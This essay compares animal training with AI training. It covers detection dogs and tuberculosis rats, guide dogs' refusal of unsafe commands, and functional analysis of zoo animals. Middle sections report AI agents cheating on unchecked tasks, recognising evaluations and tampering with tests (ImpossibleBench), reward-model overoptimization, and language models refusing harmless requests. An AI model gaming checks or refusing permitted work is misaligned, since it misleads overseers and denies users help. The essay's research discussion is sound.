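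This is weak evidence against Lit and colleagues. In a survey afterwards, both groups of handlers reported similar expectations of finding something in the last area, so the instructions may not have changed the handlers' beliefs. The experiment does show that false alerts are common even when nobody deceives the handler.

Some of the dogs' misses may also have been their handlers' mistakes. When a professional team missed a target, the dog had typically sniffed at it nine or ten seconds longer than at a comparable spot nearby. The dog had probably noticed something but didn't give a signal its handler could read.

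Dogs may work badly if handlers are made interchangeable to remove their influence. *You Are Not My Handler!* reports that nine dogs found fewer targets with an unfamiliar handler, and three of them didn't work for that person at all. Kirk traces a dispute on this point to the 1950s. The British anatomist Solly Zuckerman treated the bond between dog and handler as a source of error to be excluded, and concluded that dogs were no use for finding mines. In America, the parapsychologist J. B. Rhine concluded that well-trained dogs could find them, but he treated dog and handler as a team. A blind test avoids having to choose between these approaches, because the dog works with its familiar handler, who doesn't know where any targets are.

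### Blind tests and blank searches

In a single-blind test, the handler doesn't know where the target is but an evaluator does. The evaluator can confirm a find at once, so the handler can reward the dog in time. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* warns that the evaluator can also give away the answer to both the handler and the dog. In a double-blind test, nobody present knows where the target is.

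DeChant and colleagues compared the two methods with 53 of their teams and found no significant difference in accuracy. But their evaluator was a researcher who understood accidental cueing, and a colleague who badly wants the dog to pass may be less careful to avoid it.

Fred Helfers, a retired police dog handler, designed a double-blind certification test for drug dogs in the Pacific Northwest. According to NPR, he rolls dice to decide which cars or suitcases will contain drugs, so that handlers can't guess his habits. Sometimes the dice produce several searches in a row with nothing to find, and at one event some new teams failed such a run. Helfers thinks they couldn't accept that there was nothing there and kept leading their dogs round the car until they saw an alert.

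In the later phases of training, Mwampashi and colleagues included ten samples with the bacterium in each session and recorded two of them as negative. The trainers running the session didn't know which two, and the automatic feeder gave no food when the rats found them. By the end of training, the rats were finding 92 per cent of these blind targets, about the same rate as for the other targets, so the trainers can't have been pointing them out. The blind targets also got the rats used to being right without being fed, which happens constantly when they screen samples from real patients.

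*Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs* notes that handlers and trainers usually know where the target is during training. A dog can therefore pick up a hidden cue over weeks of lessons, and a blind test will reveal the problem only afterwards.

### Feeding a rat when nobody knows the answer

Once an animal starts real work, its trainer often can't tell which responses deserve a reward. A bomb dog at an airport may never come across a bomb. When a drug dog alerts to a car and police find nothing, the dog may have made a mistake or may have smelled drugs that were there last week. A police handler told NPR that the smell gets into clothing and the lining of car roofs. Counting every empty search as a mistake would therefore underrate some reliable dogs, but counting none would make it impossible to identify the unreliable ones.

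In Tanzania, APOPO uses rats to check sputum, the mucus that patients cough up, for tuberculosis. *Pouched Rats' Detection of Tuberculosis in Human Sputum* (Mahoney, Weetjens and colleagues, 2012) describes sessions in which each rat sniffed 70 samples through holes in the floor of a cage. Clinics had already examined the samples under a microscope and found tuberculosis in seven. The other 63 counted as unknown, because microscopy misses many cases. A rat indicated a sample by pausing over it for five seconds. If the sample was one of the seven, the rat heard a click and got mashed banana with ground food pellets. If it was one of the 63, the hole closed and the rat got nothing, whether or not the sample contained tuberculosis.

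The seven known samples kept the rats working, but the scheme could leave many correct responses unrewarded. Over the whole study, 129 samples proved positive when the researchers grew the bacteria and tested their DNA. Microscopy had found 86 of these. A rat that correctly indicated all 129 would have gone unfed for the other 43, a third of its correct responses, and those were the cases the clinics needed it to find. The rats also earned food for a few samples that the laboratory didn't confirm.

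Even so, when a response from at least two of the ten rats counted as positive, the rats identified 66 of 81 infected patients, while microscopy identified 47. Cueing can't easily explain the extra cases. The cultures took up to eight weeks to grow and the rats smelled the samples within about a week, so nobody in the room could have known which of the 63 were infected. The rats also raised many apparent false alarms, but some of these turned out to be correct. Mahoney and colleagues used a different DNA test on 60 samples that six or more rats had indicated but the laboratory had not confirmed. Eighteen were positive, compared with seven of 100 samples that the rats had passed over.

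Reither, Jugheli and colleagues (2015) ran a stricter trial, reported in *Evaluation of Giant African Pouched Rats for Detection of Pulmonary Tuberculosis*. They followed patients for months to establish who had the disease, and kept the staff who worked with the rats from knowing anything about the samples. The average rat identified 41 per cent of infected patients, compared with about 70 per cent in the earlier study. This was well below what the World Health Organization requires of a rapid test. Blinding may not account for the whole difference, because the patients and some of the rats were different, and about a quarter of the patients gave only one sample.

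Under the two-rat rule, Reither and colleagues' rats found 65 per cent of the patients whose infection was visible under a microscope and 34.5 per cent of those whose infection wasn't. Samples with fewer bacteria probably smell weaker, but the way the rats were rewarded could also have contributed to the gap. If rats earn food only for samples that microscopy has already found positive, they get far more practice with strong samples than with weak ones, and may learn to recognise what a microscope can detect. The dogs that trained on 30 grams had a similar problem with larger amounts.

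Some programmes use the opposite rule. In *Exploring canine's olfactive threshold in artificial urine for medical detection*, trainers always rewarded their dogs in double-blind sessions. This keeps a dog keen, and a few unearned rewards among many earned ones may do little harm. But a dog that worked only under this rule would have no incentive to answer correctly, because wrong answers would be rewarded too.

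### Paying for "all clear"

Most searches at airports and roadsides find nothing, so a dog is usually correct to indicate that nothing is there. If only finds earn food, the dog has nothing to gain by doing so.

Aviles-Rosa, Schultz and colleagues (2024), in *A canine model to evaluate the effect of exercise intensity and duration*, taught three dogs walking or trotting on a treadmill to report whether a target smell was present. A computer blew either the target smell or something else towards the dog. The dog could poke its nose into a port to report the target, or keep its nose out for ten seconds to report that there was none. At first the trainers rewarded both kinds of correct answer. To keep the dogs finding the target, they gradually reduced rewards for a correct "all clear" to 40 per cent of occasions, chosen at random by the computer, and continued to reward every correct alert.

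Some arithmetic shows why the lower rate should have that effect. Suppose a faint smell leaves the dog with a probability $p$ that the target is there. An alert earns food with probability $p$. If trainers reward a share $r$ of correct "all clear" answers, keeping still earns food with probability $r(1-p)$. Alerting is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{r}{1+r}.$$

If correct alerts and correct "all clear" answers always earn food, the dog should alert when the target is more likely to be present than absent. If only 40 per cent of correct "all clear" answers earn food, it should alert whenever the probability that the target is present is above about 29 per cent. If "all clear" never earns food, it should alert every time. Dogs don't calculate this, but reinforcement would push them in the same direction.

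By the end of training, the three dogs falsely alerted on 5 per cent of trials without the target and missed it on 2 per cent of trials with it. They erred towards alerting, as expected, but nobody trained other dogs at other rates for comparison.

On average, each tuberculosis rat correctly passed over 87 per cent of the uninfected samples. The formula predicts that the rats would indicate every sample, since passing over one never earned them food. The five-second pause may explain why they didn't. A rat that paused at all 70 holes would spend nearly six minutes waiting, compared with 35 seconds for a rat that paused only at the seven that earned it food.

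Trainers can reward an animal for an "all clear" only when they know it is correct. They know this for searches they set up themselves, but not for a stranger's suitcase.

### Thirty minutes with sealed parcels

*Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches* (Bunker, Calabrese and colleagues, November 2026) shows how easily training can increase both finds and false alerts. It followed up an earlier test in which 54 certified teams searched cardboard boxes. When the box tops were only folded shut, the dogs found 70 per cent of the explosives on the first day, but they found 5 per cent when the boxes were taped.

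The dogs' ordinary training seems to have taught them bad habits. Many dogs punched the middle of the lid with their noses. That gets a nose into a folded box but not a taped one, where the smell leaks out at the seams and corners. Others gave up on the parcels and searched the room, probably because searching rooms had earned them rewards more often.

Bunker and colleagues gave 13 teams less than half an hour of training each. They cut slits in a corner of each target box, had handlers reward their dogs for sniffing there, and then made the slits fewer and smaller. Most of the dogs also needed to be taught the smell of TNT, which only two had recognised in a simpler test. Before and after the training, each team searched ten taped boxes, one containing the explosive C4 and one containing TNT.

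| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| C4 found | 5 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| TNT found | 2 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| False alerts | 5, by two teams | 14, by nine teams |
| Share of all alerts that were correct | 7 of 12 | 16 of 30 |

The dogs found more than twice as many explosives, but an alert was no more likely to be correct than before. This may be worthwhile for bombs, since a missed bomb is much worse than a needless evacuation. Bunker and colleagues think the training may have made the dogs more willing to respond to weak or unclear smells. The lessons may have encouraged this, because every row of three practice boxes contained a target.

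It isn't certain that the training caused the improvement either. There was no untrained group for comparison, and in the earlier study finds in taped boxes had risen from 5 per cent on the first day to 67 per cent on the second. Repeated exposure to such boxes may therefore explain much of the improvement.

### Agents whose work can be checked only in part

A program can check every answer to a school mathematics problem. If an agent writes a research report or a large piece of software, a developer may be able to check only part of it, by verifying some of the facts or running some tests.

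A developer could easily copy the rats' scheme by mixing tasks with known answers into the others and rewarding the agent only on the known ones. A rat that goes unfed for too long may stop indicating samples, so APOPO has to include enough known positives to keep it going. Unrewarded tasks would do less damage to an agent, since under GRPO a problem doesn't affect training when all the answers to it get the same reward. A developer with a small budget could therefore include only a few known tasks, though the agent would learn only from those.

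A faulty check can be worse than no check if its errors aren't random. If a program rejects a third of correct answers at random, the model learns more slowly but still in the right direction, since correct answers still earn more than wrong ones. Microscopy misses samples with few bacteria, so its errors aren't random. Likewise, a program that always rejects an unusual kind of correct answer will train the model to stop giving answers of that kind.

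Developers often fill the gap with a reward model, a second model that learns from examples to predict how a person would score an answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) tested this approach in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using one large model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models to imitate it. They then raised a small model's scores, either by selecting the answers it scored highest or by training the model that wrote the answers. The small model's scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then fell, a decline that the small model's scores alone would not have revealed.

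It therefore helps to keep some reliable checks out of training, like the blind tests used for dogs. Qwen's gains from random rewards, for instance, would have looked like real progress in mathematics if the model had not been tested on newer problems. Even a few reliable checks can also be worth using in training, as in Cheng and colleagues' best model.

Planted tasks work only if the agent can't tell them from real ones. Suppose a developer checks a share $f$ of tasks, and cheating gains the agent $g$ when it goes unnoticed and costs it $c$ when the check catches it. Cheating pays on average if

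$$(1-f)\,g > f\,c.$$

If one task in ten is checked, the penalty for cheating has to be more than nine times the gain to deter it. But no penalty will stop an agent that recognises the checked tasks from behaving well on those and cheating on the rest. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. APOPO's known and unknown samples came from the same clinics and went through the same freezing and heating, which is a good example for anyone planting tasks.

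Coding agents have been given a test similar to Helfers's empty cars. For *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the instructions. An agent could pass only by ignoring the instructions or tampering with the tests, so every pass was a kind of false alert. In one version, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about three-quarters of the tasks. It cheated much less when it could stop and report a problem.

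*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about questions of fact. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model does best by always guessing. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90 per cent sure, and taking off nine points for a mistake. At exactly 90 per cent confidence, the expected gain from answering is $0.9 - 0.1 \times 9 = 0$, the same as for saying "I don't know".

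Answering "I don't know" is always safe under this rule, but an agent's report that a task is impossible can be wrong, just as a dog's "all clear" can. To reward such reports, developers need to mix tasks they know are impossible with hard ones that can be done. An agent may start to give up on the hard ones if giving up is rewarded as much as finishing. Aviles-Rosa and colleagues dealt with this problem in dogs by rewarding every find but only some of the correct "all clears", and a developer could try the same with agents.

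## Guide dogs: following instructions and refusing unsafe ones

A guide dog has to obey nearly every instruction from a handler who can't see the road, but refuse the few that would lead them both in front of a car or off a railway platform. Trainers call such refusals "intelligent disobedience" and teach them partway through a programme that usually ends when the dog is about two.

### From puppy to guide

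The International Guide Dog Federation's *IGDF Standards 2026* (2025) set minimum requirements for the schools it accredits. Puppies can move in with volunteers from seven weeks old, who get them used to people, noise and public places. Formal training can't start until a dog is 12 months old. Before it starts, staff assess each dog and turn away any that are nervous, aggressive or too keen to chase things.

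The dogs then work in surroundings that get harder in stages. The table shows the later phases at an American school, as described in Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Focus on the Phases* (2023).

| Phase | What the dog practises |
|---|---|
| 2 | Pulling into the harness, stopping at kerbs and going round obstacles on quiet streets |
| 3 | The same skills in varied places, some without pavements; a first test; first lessons in refusing |
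| 4 | Stairs, escalators and busier city areas; stopping for overhead obstacles |
| 5 | Public transport; vehicles that cut across its path |
| 6 | Railway platforms, crowds and revolving doors |
| 7 | Whatever still needs work |
| 8 | Final tests, then the kinds of route its future user travels |

Instructors also go back to familiar places often, to keep the dog confident and accurate.

In the final tests, the instructor wears a sleep shade while an electric vehicle pulls out in front of the team from driveways and at crossings. The instructor can't see the vehicle and so can't cue the dog, as in a blind test of a detection dog. A sighted colleague stays within arm's reach for safety. In Canada, trainers at the charity CNIB also swap dogs at this stage, so each dog learns to work for more than one person.

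An instructor matches each dog with a user by size, walking speed, temperament and the routes the user travels. The dog and user then train together for at least ten days under the federation's rules. The Seeing Eye (2026), a school in New Jersey, trains first-time users for 25 days and returning users for 18.

### How many finish

The Seeing Eye says that about 60 per cent of the dogs that return for formal training succeed, counting dogs kept for breeding as successes. In 2024 it gave the same figure as a share of puppies, which would be a better result if some puppies never reach formal training. Other organisations report lower rates. *Rejections in an non-purpose bred assistance dog population* cites success rates of 30 to 50 per cent at five American guide and service dog organisations, and 43 per cent over 13 years at another, which left out breeding dogs and medical rejections.

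Behaviour and temperament are the most common reasons for rejecting working dogs, according to *Predicting guide dog career success using machine learning and large language models*. CNIB's *In For Formal Training* mentions dogs that can't cope with the responsibility, are too easily distracted or scavenge for food.

Many guide dogs withdrawn for behaviour probably leave training before anyone finds out how well they would refuse an unsafe instruction. *An evidence-based decision assistance model for predicting training outcome* followed 1,401 dogs at the British charity Guide Dogs. On average, the dogs entered training at 14.4 months, and those withdrawn for behaviour left at 17.0 months. Advanced training there starts at about 18 months, according to *Using the incidence and impact of behavioural conditions in guide dogs*. Completion rates are therefore a poor measure of how well schools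 teach refusal.

Selection continues after dogs qualify. *A New Metric for Quantifying the Relative Impact of Risk Factors* reports that about 70 per cent of the charity's qualified dogs work until retirement, while 16 per cent are withdrawn for behaviour and 14 per cent for health. A New Zealand study, *An Investigation of the Complexities of Successful and Unsuccessful Guide Dog Matching*, found that 26.3 per cent of dogs had been unsuccessfully matched.

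### When "forward" means stay

Under the federation's standards, the handler decides when to cross a road and gives the cue. The dog must stop or refuse if a vehicle would cross its path, and must not set off again until the way is clear, even if the handler tells it to. The correct response to "forward" therefore depends on the surroundings, and a moving car or a drop has to override the cue.

Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience* explains how trainers use a clicker to teach guide dogs to refuse unsafe instructions. They first reward the dog for moving forward until it does so reliably. Then they bring it to a barrier, a ditch or a low branch and say "forward", but click and give it a treat before it can take a step, so it is rewarded for standing still and never practises walking into the hazard. The trainer touches the obstacle so that the dog connects it with the reward, and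 encourages the dog to find a way round. Trainers introduce narrow gaps later and traffic last.

A guide dog has to learn to allow for its handler's size. Its wish to avoid getting hurt may help it avoid walls and ditches, but not a branch that it can walk under but that would hit a person in the face.

Staff at Guide Dogs for the Blind train dogs for traffic by repeatedly driving cars across their path on planned routes. The dog learns to stop at a safe distance, then wait, back up or hurry on, depending on what the car does next. Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience?* (2025) describes similar exercises with reversing cars and a silent electric scooter. In these exercises, trainers reward the dog for refusing and later combine several distractions.

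*Phase 6* (2015), on a blog by volunteer puppy raisers, describes dogs at Guide Dogs for the Blind learning to avoid practice drops that resemble railway platform edges. At real stations, they stay back from the edge when there is no train and board when there is one. The station and the instruction can be the same in both cases, so the dog has to notice whether a train is there.

### Keeping refusal in its place

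A dog that earns food for refusing might start refusing at every kerb. Whole Dog Journal reports that trainers see no such effect, but gives no figures. Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023), a handlers' guide from another American school, includes advice for dogs that begin to "stick" at kerbs, which suggests that it does happen.

Pilot Dogs recommends a short exercise, preferably once on every walk. The handler stops at a quiet side road and waits for a car to approach on the near side. Just before the car pulls in front, the handler says "forward". If the dog stays put, the handler praises it gently. If it moves, the handler checks it with the harness handle and says "No, watch!" When the car has gone and the road is clear, the handler says "forward" again and they cross. The dog practises refusing and obeying the same command moments apart at the same kerb, with the car as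 the main difference. If the dog becomes reluctant to move forward, the handler drops the exercise for a few days.

In this exercise, a dog could learn to wait for the handler's hand signal and ignore the car. Handlers leave out their usual signal while the car is coming, because the driver might see it and stop for them, and they use it once the road is clear. Sometimes saying "forward" without the signal when the road is clear would prevent the dog from learning to rely on it.

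The opposite problem can develop at home. Pilot Dogs warns that if a handler habitually steps out while saying "forward", or pushes the dog on with the harness, the dog learns that responding instantly matters most.

Everyday walks also give the dog less reliable feedback than training does. Pilot Dogs tells handlers to reward the dog when it stops for traffic, but a handler may not know whether it stopped for a silent electric car or for nothing. Rewarding the stop could encourage needless refusals, while insisting on crossing could teach the dog not to refuse when it should. The Israel Guide Dog Center advises handlers not to insist. In its example, a handler, Eitan, heard a pedestrian signal and told his dog Luna to cross. She stayed put, and when he tried again she backed up slightly. Moments later a motorcycle ran the red light. If the rider had turned off before the crossing, Eitan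 might have thought Luna was being stubborn.

A needless stop usually wastes a few seconds, so accepting some makes sense. But neither Pilot Dogs nor Whole Dog Journal gives a rate for needless refusals or missed cars. Pilot Dogs warns that dogs don't know how dangerous vehicles are, and that "a correct response can never be guaranteed".

### From corrections to food

Guide-dog trainers once relied heavily on corrections. According to Whole Dog Journal, trainers around the 1990s rapped obstacles with a cane to alarm the dog and walked dogs into moving cars to teach them to stop.

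Guide Dogs for the Blind adopted clickers and food rewards gradually. Pouliot (2007), in *Click On This!*, dates the school's first clicker trials to 2000, general use of food rewards to 2001 and clickers in formal training to 2005. Many trainers had feared that dogs trained with food would beg or scavenge, so the school had the dogs fed only by hand, by their own handler and in a fixed position. Pouliot, who led the change, later said that clicker-trained dogs were better at ignoring food than dogs trained the old way.

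The best-known figures appear in *Guide Dogs for the Blind changes training methods* (Richmond, 2014). About 45 to 50 per cent of dogs entering formal training became guides under the old methods, compared with 60 to 85 per cent with clicker training. The rise could be anywhere from 10 to 40 percentage points.

These figures compare different years, and the training method was not the only thing that changed between them. In Karen Pryor Clicker Training's *The Dynamics of Being a Changemaker* (2013), Pouliot explains that the school wanted to succeed with more sensitive dogs, partly because its clients were getting older and found such dogs easier to manage. A change in the kind of dog it wanted could have affected how many passed. The streets were also getting harder for guide dogs, which should have lowered the success rate, so the comparison could either overstate or understate the effect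 of clicker training. In 2007 Pouliot credited clicker training with the school's results only "in part".

The official pilot involved two dogs that other trainers considered difficult. Karen Pryor Clicker Training's *A Click from the Start* also mentions a small test in which clicker-trained puppies graduated more often, but it gives no numbers and doesn't describe the comparison group.

Rewards may well have helped, but we can't tell from these reports how much the food, the clicker and the reduction in corrections each contributed. In the experiments with pet dogs, adding a click to food didn't speed up learning, which gives some reason to doubt that the clicker mattered most. A trial that randomly assigned dogs to methods would need about 170 dogs in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 65 per cent. A large school could run one, since The Seeing Eye breeds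 about 500 puppies a year.

Schools still use some corrections. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Managing Your Guide Dog* lists responses to a distracted dog in order of intensity, from a verbal cue up to a time out and finally a correction. The federation forbids shock collars, prong collars and collars made entirely of chain, and requires the least intrusive method likely to work. The dogs' welfare is a good reason for such rules even if rewards do not produce more graduates.

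### Look-alike requests to language models

Developers train language models to decline harmful requests, but the models sometimes also decline harmless ones that resemble them. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A model that has learned to refuse any request containing "shoot" is like a guide dog that refuses to cross at every kerb, even when the road is clear.

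Kim and Kim split each refusal in the training data into two parts, a stock statement of refusal and an explanation of why the request was harmful. Training on the stock statements made models more likely to rely on superficial cues. Models trained on the explanations alone refused fewer harmless requests and remained about as safe.

Pairing a harmful request with a similar harmless one can test whether a model has learned the right difference between them. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) pairs a request for help with embezzling from an employer with one for help with handling the employer's money honestly. But a model could pass this test by reacting to the word "embezzle". That is harder to do with the paper's series of requests about money, which runs from making a monthly budget, to moving money between one's own accounts to avoid a fee, to keeping cash deposits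 below the reporting threshold, to laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses 300 requests at five levels of harm, with extra ones at the borderline level, where models are most likely to refuse safe requests or comply with harmful ones.

Developers need to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as how often it helps with harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything never helps anyone do harm. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) describes one method that makes words such as "Sorry" less likely in a model's answer, and another that makes refusals more likely, which causes the model to refuse many harmless requests. The paper also reports that models trained to stop refusing harmless requests still refuse many of them, because there are few suitable training examples.

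When few requests are harmful, most of a model's refusals can be mistakes even if it rarely refuses a harmless request. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. In 1,000 requests it will refuse about one harmful request and ten harmless ones, so about nine refusals in ten are mistakes.

Schools can give a dog that keeps making mistakes another career. They also breed for temperament and match each dog that passes with a suitable user. The reliability of working guide dogs is therefore weaker evidence for the training method than it looks, because a large share of the dogs that received the training are no longer among them. A developer can likewise discard a bad version of a model, but the version it releases may have to serve millions of people with very different needs.

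A guide dog also refuses because of something it can perceive, such as an oncoming car, and doesn't need to know why its handler wants to cross. The handler can wear down the dog's training by rushing it, but can't persuade it that there is no car. A model often has to judge what someone intends, and its main evidence may be what that person has chosen to write. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* tests this weakness by inserting into a model's reasoning increasingly strong arguments that a harmful request is innocent.

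Developers can reduce a model's need to guess users' intentions by having it consider what its answer would make possible. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it had trained GPT-5 to do this, judging the safety of its own output instead of only sorting users' requests into safe and unsafe. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 treats needless refusal as a real downside. It suggests that the model imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best across that group.

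## Finding and removing the cause of unwanted behaviour, in zoos and in language models

Guide-dog schools can give a dog with bad habits another career, but a zoo usually has to keep the animal it has. Suppose a chimpanzee throws faeces at its keepers. It may like the commotion, it may have learned that a keeper will offer juice to calm it down, or it may want the keepers to leave. Walking away in silence would be a good response in the first two cases but a bad one in the third, because the chimpanzee would get what it wanted.

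A functional analysis is an experiment that tests such explanations by varying the consequences of the behaviour. Fernandez and Martin credit Skinner with the idea and the psychologist Brian Iwata and colleagues with the standard procedure, which dates from 1982. Clinicians have used it on self-injury, aggression and food refusal in people, and a few researchers have since tried it on animals.

### Five ways to greet a dog

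Pfaller-Sadovsky, Arnott and Hurtado-Parrado (2019), in *Using Principles from Applied Behaviour Analysis to Address an Undesired Behaviour*, tried this approach on five pet dogs that jumped up at people. To count jumps consistently, they defined a jump as having both front legs off the ground and some part of the dog touching its owner above the ankle. The owner then came through the door several times, and a different rule applied for the three minutes after each entry.

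| Condition | What the owner did | What a jump earned |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Ignored the dog | Ten seconds of touching or talking |
| Object | Kept back something the dog liked | The object |
| Demand | Kept giving instructions | Ten seconds without instructions |
| Ignore | Ignored the dog | Nothing |
| Play | Gave the dog a toy, and attention every ten seconds | Nothing extra |

The conditions came in random order, with five-minute breaks between them. Play is the baseline, because a dog that already has a toy and company has little reason to jump for them. If a dog jumps much more in one of the other conditions, the consequence in that condition probably maintains the jumping. A dog that jumps just as much when jumping brings no response may simply enjoy jumping.

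Four of the five dogs jumped to get an object and one jumped for attention. Owners are often told to step on the lead, spray the dog or teach it to sit, but Pfaller-Sadovsky and colleagues point out that people give this advice without first finding out why the dog jumps. Advice to ignore the dog would also be incomplete for the four that jumped for an object, if they still got the toy.

The test may have favoured objects, though, because the owners had picked things they already knew the dogs jumped for. A functional analysis also shows only that a consequence can maintain a behaviour, not that it did so before the test. A dog that gets its toy for every jump might learn during the experiment to jump for the toy.

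For treatment, each owner gave their dog its reward at set times, whatever it was doing, so that it no longer needed to jump to get it. One owner had dropped out by then, leaving four dogs. Pfaller-Sadovsky and colleagues report less jumping in three of them, but in one of the three the fall was small enough to be chance (p = 0.22), so two successes out of four is a fairer count.

### Chimpanzees, a baboon and a vulture

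*Functional Analysis and Treatment of Human-Directed Undesirable Behavior* (Martin, Bloomsmith and colleagues, 2011) did the same for a captive chimpanzee that threw faeces and spat at people. Some of the results appear in an earlier thesis, *Functional analysis and treatment of human-directed undesirable behaviors in captive chimpanzees* (Martin, 2008). The first of the two chimpanzees in the thesis threw and spat most when this earned both attention and juice. It also did so to get rid of something unpleasant. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, where "negative" means only that the reward is the removal of something.

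Based on this result, the treatment stopped rewarding throwing and spitting and taught the chimpanzee an acceptable way to ask for what those behaviours had been getting it. Its unwanted behaviour fell by 90 per cent. Extinction alone might also have reduced the throwing, but it would have left the chimpanzee with no way to get a keeper's attention and good reason to try something else.

Fernandez and Martin list five such studies of species that live in zoos.

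| Animal | Unwanted behaviour | Main consequence that maintained it |
|---|---|---|
| Olive baboon | Pulling its hair, biting its hands and feet | Human attention |
| Black-and-white ruffed lemur | Aggression towards people | Human attention |
| Rhesus macaque | Making a noise | Food |
| Chimpanzee | Throwing, spitting, screaming, shaking the cage | Human attention and juice |
| Black vulture | Plucking its feathers | Human attention |

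The treatments reduced the behaviour in all five. They consisted of extinction, rewards for some other behaviour, free rewards or a mixture of these.

The baboon and the vulture are the most surprising cases. A keeper who sees an animal injuring itself will naturally go over to it, and a visitor may call out. If this attention maintains the behaviour, these kind responses make it worse. But withdrawing all attention would be cruel to an animal that wants company, so it makes more sense to give it attention when it isn't injuring itself.

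The published results probably make the method look more successful than it is. *Functional analyses of undesirable behavior by nonhumans* (2023), a review of 13 articles, reports a clear outcome for 32 of 33 animals. It includes one chimpanzee, but Martin's thesis had two, and none of the consequences Martin tested explained the second one's behaviour. Adding that animal would make the count 32 of 34, which is still impressive, but other failures may never have been written up, even in a thesis.

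Researchers often find that human attention is the cause, partly because they can test only consequences that they can give and withhold, and attention and food are easy to control. Fernandez and Martin expect that many odd behaviours in zoos depend on other animals, or on a sensation the behaviour itself produces. Researchers cannot remove the feeling of a plucked feather for three minutes and then restore it. The method is also slow and labour-intensive, so it suits a persistent problem between an animal and its keepers better than a passing nuisance.

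### When the reward is distance

Some animals threaten people to make them go away. For these animals, *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* (Heidenreich and Pedersen, 2026) proposes using distance as the reward. The keeper approaches a little, and leaves when the animal is calm instead of when it charges. Offering the animal food doesn't address its reason for threatening people.

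Heidenreich and Pedersen's main case is a male tiger at Copenhagen Zoo that was aggressive towards a keeper called Holger. The zoo had first tried feeding the tiger while Holger approached. The tiger ate but kept watching him, and stopped eating when he got close. They argue that this procedure punished calm behaviour, because Holger came closer whenever the tiger ate calmly.

In the new procedure, a second keeper fed the tiger for staying settled. He couldn't see where Holger was, so the food didn't depend on Holger's movements. Holger started about two metres away, the shortest distance the building allowed, took a small step forward and stepped back before the tiger reacted. He watched its whiskers, lips and ears for the first signs of tension. If it growled, he withdrew at once. That rewarded the growl, but the team preferred rewarding a slight threat to waiting for a serious one, and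 they took the growl as a sign that the step had been too big.

After eight sessions over about five weeks, totalling 42 minutes of contact, Holger could stand at the fence for ten seconds without aggression from the tiger. He later fed it and trained it for medical procedures, and it has not gone back to threatening him since March 2023.

In the second case, a fire alarm and a night of cold air had made an orangutan at Dublin Zoo reluctant to enter her sleeping quarters. Keepers gave her food for reaching each point on the way in. When she behaved calmly there, they rewarded her by letting her leave. At first, she only had to stay inside for one second. She went in fully the same afternoon, and the keepers were able to close the door.

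These are case reports by people who promote the method, and neither includes a comparison. The tiger had already been around Holger during earlier feeding sessions, for an amount of time that nobody recorded in detail, and any tiger might get used to a man who keeps backing away. The keepers also worked out what each animal wanted by watching it, without running the test conditions of a functional analysis. Heidenreich and Pedersen contrast their results with a capybara whose fear took 52.5 hours of food-based treatment to reduce, but the species and the fear were both different. The case of Fauna, the petting-zoo sheep whose trainer rewarded her by walking away, is better evidence, because she generally came only as close as he required at the time. Heidenreich and Pedersen also cite a recent series with three tigers whose aggression stopped only after trainers began using distance as the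 reward.

One danger is that someone will frighten an animal on purpose to reward it with relief. Heidenreich and Pedersen rule this out by limiting the method to things that are already in the animal's life or necessary for its care, such as a keeper, a syringe or a door. They also insist that retreating or growling must always continue to bring the animal relief.

### Pryor's eight methods

Pryor's *Don't Shoot the Dog* sorts every way of getting rid of a behaviour into eight methods. *The Eight Ways of Changing Behavior* (Pryor, 2009) adapts the list for owners of show dogs. She calls the first four methods "bad fairies" and the last four "good fairies".

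| Method | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Get rid of the animal | Giving away a dog that won't show | It learns nothing, and the next dog gets the same handler |
| 2. Punishment | Jerking the lead when the dog sniffs the ground | The dog sniffs when the handler isn't looking |
| 3. Negative reinforcement | Slackening a tight lead when the dog lifts its head | Something unpleasant has to come first |
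| 4. Extinction | Taking no notice of whining | The behaviour may get worse before it fades, and may return |
| 5. Train an incompatible behaviour | Paying the dog to walk with its nose in the air | The old behaviour may return if the new one stops paying |
| 6. Put it on cue | Rewarding barking only on request, then not requesting it | The trainer has to reward the unwanted behaviour for a while |
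| 7. Reward everything else | Giving a fearful dog treats for doing anything normal | It takes a treat every ten seconds or so |
| 8. Change the motivation | Letting a lonely dog that barks all night sleep indoors | Someone has to identify the motive correctly |

Pryor sees little use in functional analysis. She writes that "it is rarely productive to ask why a dog does what it does", although she has just explained that a dog barks all night because it is lonely. She advises owners to choose a replacement behaviour and reward that. This often works, since a dog rewarded well enough for holding its head up will stop sniffing, whatever it gained from sniffing. But the evidence from people is against her advice as a general rule. *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* (Fisher, Greer and colleagues, 2018) reports that reviews of many studies have found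 treatments based on a functional analysis more effective than similar treatments without one.

Extinction has the best-documented side effects. In *Side Effects of Extinction* (1999), Lerman, Iwata and Wallace examined records of 41 people treated for self-injury. In nearly half the cases, the behaviour increased at first or the person became aggressive. Both were much less common when clinicians combined extinction with another treatment. The initial increase, called an extinction burst, is dangerous partly because the keeper may give in. If she ignores ten ordinary screams but rewards a louder eleventh, she teaches the animal to scream louder.

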